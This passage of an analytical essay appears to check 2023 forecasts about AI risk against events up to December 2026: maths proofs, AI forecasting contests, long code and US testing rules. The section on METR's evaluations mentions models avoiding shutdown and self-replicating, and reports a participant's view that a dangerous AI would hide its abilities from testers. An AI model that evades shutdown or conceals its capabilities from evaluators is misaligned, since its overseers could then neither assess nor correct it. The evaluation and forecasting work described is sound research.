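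Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of forecasts, including some from LEAP, with what had happened by October 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The order was the same on the tournament's AI tests. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

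Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI systems had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and they reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. In a separate survey in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

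Todd's own errors suggest how such forecasts go wrong. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. Todd had also thought about test scores in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, but in percentage points it is equivalent only to a rise from 10% to 12%. Thinking in percentage points therefore makes small early gains easy to dismiss.

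These results also explain why a rule that extends trends is hard to beat but also hard to use because a forecaster in 2025 had to decide which trend to extend.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some had not reached their deadlines, so underestimates were easier to find than overestimates. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue from leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. They underestimated what AI could do more than they underestimated its effects on the economy.

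Some forecasters did considerably better on similar questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on tests of software repair and simple computer use. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

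The FrontierMath forecasters had a useful starting point, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the top score from 2% to 24%. Still, the result shows that it was possible to forecast AI progress a year ahead. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong if it includes the people in this survey.

### The two groups in 2026

By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. The table gives median forecasts from two Forecasting Research Institute surveys, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

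| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which they will agree, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| Length of task on which AI succeeds 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
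| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts'. In LEAP in 2026, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions differ, however. LEAP's requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

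Superforecasters had also changed their views more than experts over the previous nine months. LEAP asked twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them fell by about half. Most respondents moved by no more than one level. If superforecasters had been the furthest behind, as Todd found, one would hope that they, as good forecasters, would revise more.

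Even these forecasts soon looked low. During the first survey, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached a time horizon of three hours and six minutes at the 80% success rate. Both groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were less than half an hour higher.

On the AGI question, forecasters predict the panel's opinion, which may differ from their own view of when AGI will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a critic, titotal, pointed out that it had misdescribed a question of this kind.

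Despite closer agreement about AI's abilities, superforecasters and experts still disagreed somewhat about its effects. About 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Yet superforecasters also gave a major harmful event a higher probability than experts did.

These surveys do not show whether the groups have also come closer on the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Even the higher figure is below the 12% that the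 tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. This may be because the surveys included a broader range of experts.

The difference between 2% and 10% suggests that the pace of progress could be more informative than most of the 2023 cruxes. Suppose an expert gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance and, to keep the example simple, the slow one 75%. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one, the expert's overall estimate is 4%. Learning which scenario came true would then have about 8% of the maximum value of information, compared with a median of 2.43% for the concerned camp's best crux. But the rapid scenario covers many developments, and the expert would still be uncertain about catastrophe after learning it had happened. Forecasters who expected more danger from rapid progress said it would leave governments and society less time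 to adapt. Some of the others thought smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

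## What has already happened on the questions set for 2030

By December 2026, about half the time between the 2023 forecasts and their deadlines had passed. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't appear to have ruled on any of the 33 events it asked the two camps about in 2023. Readers can still check what has happened against the rules that Rosenberg and colleagues published. AI has already done one thing that both camps thought unlikely and may have done another that both thought likely.

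The table covers six of the 33 questions. The last two columns give each camp's median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100, first if the answer is yes and then if it is no. For METR, the figures come from the one-hour forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | Position in December 2026 | Concerned, risk if yes / no | Skeptics, risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Terms met | 20% / 23.75% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
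| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | Arguably met | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Undecided, about level | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| METR finds dangerous autonomous capabilities | 25% | 1% | Undecided | 25% / 22.78% | 1% / 0.10% |
| US regulation requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | Not met so far | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
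| The median XPT superforecaster puts existential risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | Depends on a survey in 2030 | 28% / 16.67% | 1% / 0.02% |

### A famous problem in mathematics

FRI asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple rule for turning one whole number into another. David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 problems around 1900, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decided that "key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system".

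In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

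On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, it is a Millennium Prize problem. It is also part of Hilbert's eighth problem. According to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. He wrote no conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid.

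The panel could still ask who supplied the key pieces. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search, starting with an easier setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. But FRI's rule doesn't require the AI to work alone. The panel would answer no only if it denied AI the credit for both the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which seems very unlikely.

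The skeptics gave this event twice the probability that the concerned experts did, so its occurrence favors their forecast by 2 to 1, which is weak evidence. Their higher forecast also suggests that people who doubt AI will cause a catastrophe don't necessarily expect less of AI in every field.

Judging by their 2023 answers, neither camp should now be much more worried. The skeptics' median forecast would be 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The concerned camp's median would be 20% after a yes, lower than the 23.75% after a no.

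Seven of the eight concerned participants who answered this question would be more worried after a yes. The group's median falls only because the eighth would be less worried. Among the nine skeptics who answered, three would be more worried and six wouldn't change their forecasts.

Participants spent about ten minutes on the question and gave few reasons. But some skeptics said elsewhere in the study that physical skills would be harder for AI than abstract reasoning and would matter more for taking control of the world. This fits the skeptics' indifference, since a proof about prime numbers is little evidence of what robots will be able to do.

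They may still react more strongly than they predicted. FRI asked only what they would think if AI solved at least one of these problems by 2030. Someone who pictured a single success in 2029 might be more impressed by two successes within three months in 2026, which would suggest faster progress. Kai Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and most of the skeptics who considered such a result in 2023 would have said it is not.

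### AI against teams of superforecasters

The forecasting question was whether an AI system in 2030 would be more accurate than the median of a team of ten superforecasters when both forecast the same 100 events. Half the questions would be on topics with a long record of past data, such as the price of oil or the number of flu cases, and half would be on topics without one, such as who will win a close mayoral race in a small town in New York. FRI would measure accuracy with Brier scores, which average the squared difference between each forecast and what happened.

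Nobody has run that exact contest, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a similar one called ForecastBench. It also has two kinds of question, some generated from data series and others taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters.

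The best AI entry came from the company Cassi AI. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability. Superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall, but if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a lead that large about 41% of the time. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites, which often call for judgment about one-off events. On the data questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

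The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench. FRI has since used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but FRI accepts the underlying point and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

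A contest with live human opponents gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points.

The 2023 question is harder for AI than this contest in one respect, because it requires a single AI system and Wilson's result pools ten. When Wilson ranked bots and people individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Since a team's median is usually more accurate than a typical member, no single bot had clearly beaten the team by that summer. Pooling more bots didn't help either, as a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

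A bot called laertes led the individual rankings in the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20, with people in second and third place (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

If AI keeps improving, even slowly, it should win the contest FRI described well before 2030. That would favor the concerned camp's forecast by about 1.7 to 1, nearly canceling the skeptics' advantage on mathematics. It would also double the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe, from 0.10% to 0.20%, and the concerned camp's would be 26% instead of 21%.

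An AI that wins such a contest may not be better at the questions in FRI's 2023 study. Every crux depends on conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how one event would change the chance of another. Alexander lists conditional forecasting first among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

### Ten thousand lines of reliable code

This question, which FRI took from Metaculus, is whether AI will, before January 1, 2030, reliably write programs longer than 10,000 lines that contain no bugs.

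The Riemann proof is about 1,700 times that length. Kai Williams thinks it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people had ever written, so AI must have produced most of it. A Lean proof that passes the checkers is about as close to bug-free as code can be. The main remaining risk is that the theorem stated in the code differs from the one mathematicians had in mind. Yates says experts need to check for this.

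But most software, unlike a mathematical proof, has to do things that no checker can fully confirm. A company's payroll program, for example, has to handle messy data and do what its users want. One huge success also doesn't show that AI can repeat it reliably. The Mythos preview that METR tested in May 2026 still failed a fifth of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Most people wouldn't call that reliable, and a program of 10,000 lines usually takes a person much longer than three hours. On the other hand, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the previous best as an hour and a half when it opened its survey less than three weeks earlier, so a result from May is a poor guide to performance in December.

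A fair judge could therefore answer either way today. Both camps expected a yes by 2030, so a yes would give them less information than a no. The concerned camp's median forecast would be 25% after a yes and 16% after a no, while the skeptics' would be 0.12% in both cases.

If the questions on mathematics, forecasting and coding all resolve as yes, and are treated as independent evidence, together they would favor the skeptics' forecasts by only about 1.2 to 1. That is almost no reason to trust one camp over the other, though AI's progress since 2023 may have surprised both.

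### Required testing in the United States

The camps differed most on whether the US government "implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed". That single line is the question's whole resolution rule. So far, the skeptics' forecast looks better.

No federal law does that for advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, one of which would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None has become law. The White House and leading AI companies signed an accord on safety measures on September 29, 2026, but the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so a company that tests its models under the accord is not complying with a regulation.

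The concerned camp's 80% forecast may still turn out to be right, since at least three years remain. The deadline is unclear because FRI set some of the 2023 questions to close on January 1, 2030 and others on December 31, but worded this one only as "by 2030". FRI also didn't specify whether testing one kind of AI, such as medical software, would be enough. A narrow law passed in 2030 could therefore lead to a dispute over which camp was right.

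Whether the government requires testing would not change the catastrophe forecasts of five of the seven concerned participants who answered, or of seven of the ten skeptics. The others would be less worried if it did.

### METR's evaluations

The question resolves yes only if evaluators find that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Evaluators have found that AI can complete much longer software tasks than it could in 2023. This is evidence about whether a model could carry out a long plan, but it doesn't show that a model could keep copies of itself running while people tried to delete them. The question should count as undecided until an evaluator finds all three abilities or 2030 ends.

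Evidence on the separate abilities could accumulate for years without clearly resolving the question as yes. Kim, one of the two skeptics who would go up to 5%, would do so only if the result were real, and would give much less weight to a model that merely passed "a toy model threshold of some researchers". So if METR announced a borderline finding, some skeptics might accept that the question had resolved as yes and still keep their low forecasts.

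Rosenberg and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for how much a yes would change people's minds. Their main results give medians of 25% for the concerned camp and 1% for the skeptics, but an appendix gives 30.5% and 0.25% for the same question. A yes would make the median skeptic ten times as worried according to the first set of figures, but only two and a half times as worried according to the second.

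Ume, a concerned participant, expected to go from 60% to 3% if METR reported a yes, a much larger move than either median and in the opposite direction. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them from its testers, so a system that revealed them would most likely share its developers' aims. A yes from METR could therefore raise or lower participants' concern, depending on why they think the model revealed its abilities.

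### Whether anyone has changed their mind

FRI doesn't appear to have surveyed the 22 participants again, so how much their forecasts have changed remains unmeasured. Rosenberg and colleagues identified participants only by aliases, so outsiders can't match a public statement to a 2023 forecast unless the participant comes forward.

Some forecasters have said publicly that they were wrong about AI's abilities. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought they were close, partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, which de Neufville had thought language models couldn't do. Todd likewise revisited a 2025 article that critics had accused of repeating AI companies' hype and concluded that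 it had underestimated the rate of progress.

These are changes of mind about what AI can do, and neither writer is known to have belonged to the 2023 camps. But de Neufville's reasoning shows how a mathematical result could matter more than FRI's participants expected, because it changed de Neufville's view about a quite different ability. A skeptic might similarly conclude that AI will master other things sooner than they had thought, and so worry more about catastrophe. Participants who spent ten minutes on the question in 2023 may not have thought through the consequences that far.

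The best evidence of real changes in opinion comes from a different group, the LEAP panel. Its members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 twice, in 2025 and in the spring of 2026. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their ratings by more than one level and 11% lowered them by more than one. The superforecasters' most common choice went from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The panel gave these answers before either of the famous mathematical results, and higher ratings of AI's importance don't necessarily mean that members think it is more dangerous.

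The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts saw a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These figures can't show whether estimates of the danger have changed since the 2023 study, because the people, the outcome and the dates all differ.

The question of whether superforecasters will become more worried has the same problem. It depends on a new survey in 2030 of the superforecasters who took part in the 2022 tournament. The rule also uses the term "AI X-risk", which is broader than extinction, but its starting point is their 2022 forecast of extinction, 0.38%. If FRI used the broader term in 2030, part of any rise would come from the change in definition.

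A new survey of the 2023 participants would be simple to run, and it could test whether their forecasts changed as their old answers implied. The skeptics' median answers imply that the mathematical result should multiply a skeptic's forecast by about 1.2, and that AI beating superforecasters should multiply it by about 2. A skeptic who started at 0.1% would rise only to about 0.24%, even if they treated these as independent evidence. If the survey found that the skeptics' median had reached 1%, they might have misjudged in 2023 how they would react, or something that FRI never asked about might have worried them. To find out, FRI would have to ask for their reasons, as it did in 2023.
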